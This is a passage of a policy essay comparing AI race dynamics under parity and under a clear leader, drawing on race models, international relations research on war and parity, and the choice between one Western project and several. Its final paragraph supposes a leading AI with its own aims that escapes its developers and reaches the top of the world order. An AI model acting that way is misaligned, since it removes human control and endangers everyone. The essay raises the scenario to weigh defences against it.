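More teams and more hostility raise the risk in every row. Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to take risks. But adding teams can also lower the risk. If µ is 5, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

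When every team knows every team's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, while one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1 and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. A coalition that narrows the gap therefore leaves the leader less room to be careful.

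The model leaves out most of what might make parity safe. Its race ends once one team builds the first AI, so nobody can copy a better design, contain another team's failure or agree on inspections. The model shows how competition can reduce caution, but not whether a world with several powerful AIs would be more dangerous than a world with one.

### Perfect parity and near parity

A more recent model, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), assumes that developers race both because the first to arrive gains a commercial prize and because each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates for everyone. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on the computing power each may use to make AI more capable would stretch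 this to 69 months and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The benefit of waiting also depends on safety researchers continuing to learn steadily, so that each month of research makes later systems less dangerous. If they learned little until they could study the more advanced systems, a delay would be worth much less.

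Gan finds, like Armstrong and colleagues, that each company has more reason to race when more companies compete. But if every company published all its findings about capabilities at once, they would slow down to the pace of the common rule. No company could get ahead, so none would gain by moving faster, and each would bear all the danger its research added.

Perfect parity removes the race, but near parity can make it fiercer, since a small effort may be enough to take the lead. Real companies are much closer to near parity, because they publish late and keep some research private. What they do publish reaches foreign rivals as well, and publishing everything would also give dangerous methods to people outside the race.

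### More people with dangerous AI

Suppose each organisation with an AI that can design a deadly virus has a one in 1,000 chance per year of misusing it or letting someone steal it. With five such organisations, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 0.5%. With 1,000, it is 63%. These figures are invented to illustrate how quickly the risk grows as more organisations have access.

Parity doesn't require wide access to AI. Ten governments with comparable, well-guarded AI would have parity with one another. A coalition can therefore seek parity among its members and the leader without publishing its most dangerous models. Everyone else would then depend on the governments that had those models, and Buterin's worry about concentrated power would apply to those governments as a group.

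### Whether equal states fight more

*The Balance of Power and War*, a teaching text, sets out two opposing theories of how the distribution of power affects peace. According to balance-of-power theory, a state much stronger than the rest will force its will on them, which eventually leads to war, so parity is safer. According to power transition theory, a dominant state at the top of a hierarchy sets rules that suit it, and a much weaker challenger won't fight because it would lose. War becomes likely when a challenger that dislikes the rules has nearly caught up with the dominant state or is overtaking it.

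A coalition that catches up with an AI leader would create this situation. *Power parity, commitment to change, and war*, by Lemke and Werner (1996), describes the theory as combining the opportunity to fight, which comes from near-equal power, with the willingness to fight, which comes from dissatisfaction. A coalition could limit the danger by making clear that it wants to avoid domination rather than take the leader's place, though the leader might not believe it.

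Statistical studies disagree about how dangerous parity is. *Dangerous Liaisons* (Sobek and Wells, 2013) examined all pairs of states from 1816 to 2001 and found that power transitions increase the risk of militarized disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. The risk didn't depend on the states being powerful or having conflicting preferences, so the theory seems to apply to more than a superpower and its main challenger.

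Gibler (2017) offers a different explanation in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*. States often become independent in regional clusters, and their relative strength then changes little. Neighbours of similar strength may therefore fight because of how they became states, for example because they never settled their borders. In data covering the same period of nearly two centuries, controlling for any one of several measures of these early conditions eliminates the statistical link between parity and new disputes. Gibler finds no link at all between parity and wars.

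A leader's growth could be dangerous. Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, found that unequal pairs of countries appear less prone to conflict, but that more powerful countries are more prone to it because they have greater means and stronger reasons to fight. The second effect outweighs the first, so the risk of conflict rises when only one country becomes more powerful. An AI leader would therefore not make the world more peaceful simply by extending its lead.

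*Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reports no consensus on whether parity or preponderance is more likely to start disputes. It suggests that scholars have neglected how a state's strength weakens with distance. Distance matters less for software than for armies, however. These studies all cover a period in which power usually shifted over decades. If AI lets countries overtake one another within months, they may go through many dangerous transitions without settling into a lasting balance.

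### Races behind a clear leader

A clear lead doesn't end a race if the others keep trying to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people competed in a simplified race and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so unsafe development by one side could lead the other to do the same.

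This result conflicts with part of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team far enough behind has no reason to cut safety. People in a game may not behave like governments or companies, but the result gives some reason to expect that a large lead would make the leader more careful and its challengers less so. Rendall and colleagues think that weaker states losing ground might even let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions.

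Trying to gain a clear lead can also start a race. Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. An American frontrunner that sped up to stay ahead could provoke such a race and lose the safety it hoped to gain.

In the race model, a coalition can also reduce racing by merging teams or sharing the benefits. If four challengers merge into one project, five teams become two. With µ and e at 1 and no information about capabilities, the risk falls from 80% to 50%. If the leader guarantees the loser half of what winning would be worth, e falls from 1 to 0.5 and two teams have no reason to cut safety. A guarantee of access can therefore make everyone safer, even though its main purpose is to protect the weaker side.

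The remaining option is for everyone to slow down together. Gan finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partway. A coalition that slowed down without the leader would therefore reduce the danger a little and probably fall further behind. If the leader agreed to slow down too, parity could help, because each side could punish the other for cheating.

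No such agreement exists among the leading American companies. In late September 2026, five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but includes no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects audits to reduce risk somewhat if they lead companies to do more safety work, but not to slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from moving faster.

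### One Western project or several

The same choice arises inside the leading bloc. The United States and its allies could merge their work on human-level AI into one project or leave it to several companies. Forethought compares the two:

| Issue | For one project | For several projects |
|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western developers | No Western rival to beat | Regulation could limit racing, and companies may also compete to be safest |
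| Racing with China | Pooled computing power might extend the American lead | China might merge its own projects and speed up |
| Power | A government could build in checks and balances | Rivals can expose misconduct and must sell their best systems to compete |
| Theft | Fewer separate systems to protect, and more money and government help to protect them | A single project might attract earlier and more serious attacks |

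A larger lead could make the United States less hurried by giving it more time to pause when AI became dangerous. With a seven-month lead, for example, it could pause for four months and still be three months ahead. But Forethought warns that a project created to beat China might be politically harder to stop. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the project, and China might try to delay it, for instance by blockading Taiwan.

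Forethought considers it very unclear whether a single project would be better than several competing ones, but its best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. A government could limit that power by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and by banning the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But a powerful project might later ignore these policies or persuade the government to repeal them, while a company facing competitors can't end the competition so easily.

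This conclusion depends partly on the view that governments can control the worst effects of racing among Western companies. The White House Accord suggests that governments have so far done little about the speed of that race. Someone who expects developers to lose control of advanced AI would also care more about racing and less about who owns the winning project, but might still reject a merger if it made China race harder.

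Countries outside the United States have an extra reason to prefer several American developers to one. Companies that compete for customers usually sell better systems, sooner and at lower prices. A single project could keep its best AI for itself and its government without losing business to a rival.

### How the answer depends on the leader

Suppose a clear leader has a probability L of losing control of its AI and, if it keeps control, a probability a of using its power to dominate everyone permanently. The total risk from a clear lead is then 1 − (1 − L)(1 − a). Parity is safer if its combined risk from racing, war and misuse is lower.

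If the leader is a democracy, voters, courts and a free press may restrain it. Suppose, with invented figures, that L and a are both 10%. The total risk is then 19%, and parity would be worse if its risk were, say, 25%. But there are reasons to think a is higher. Foreigners cannot vote out a government that mistreats them. Amadori and colleagues also doubt whether a state that won the race could stay stable internally. If a few people used its AI to seize power, other countries would face a dictatorship with a decisive advantage.

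The case for parity is much stronger against a small group that answers to nobody, such as the leaders of a coup or of a company that had escaped government control. If a is 60% and L is still 10%, the total risk is 64%, and parity would be safer even if it were quite dangerous. These comparisons assume that permanent dictatorship is as bad as human extinction. Anyone who thinks extinction is much worse should accept less additional risk from racing in order to prevent a dictatorship.

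If the leader is an AI with its own aims, its developers have already lost control, and nobody can rely on laws, voters or promises to restrain it. Rendall and colleagues warn that such an AI could itself end up at the top of the international hierarchy. Parity would then be valuable, because other actors who still controlled comparable AI might be able to contain it. But if they had reached parity by racing and neglecting safety, they might have lost control of their own AI too. To protect themselves against this kind of leader, the others need AI that is strong enough to resist it and safe enough to trust. A common slowdown would give them more time to build such AI.
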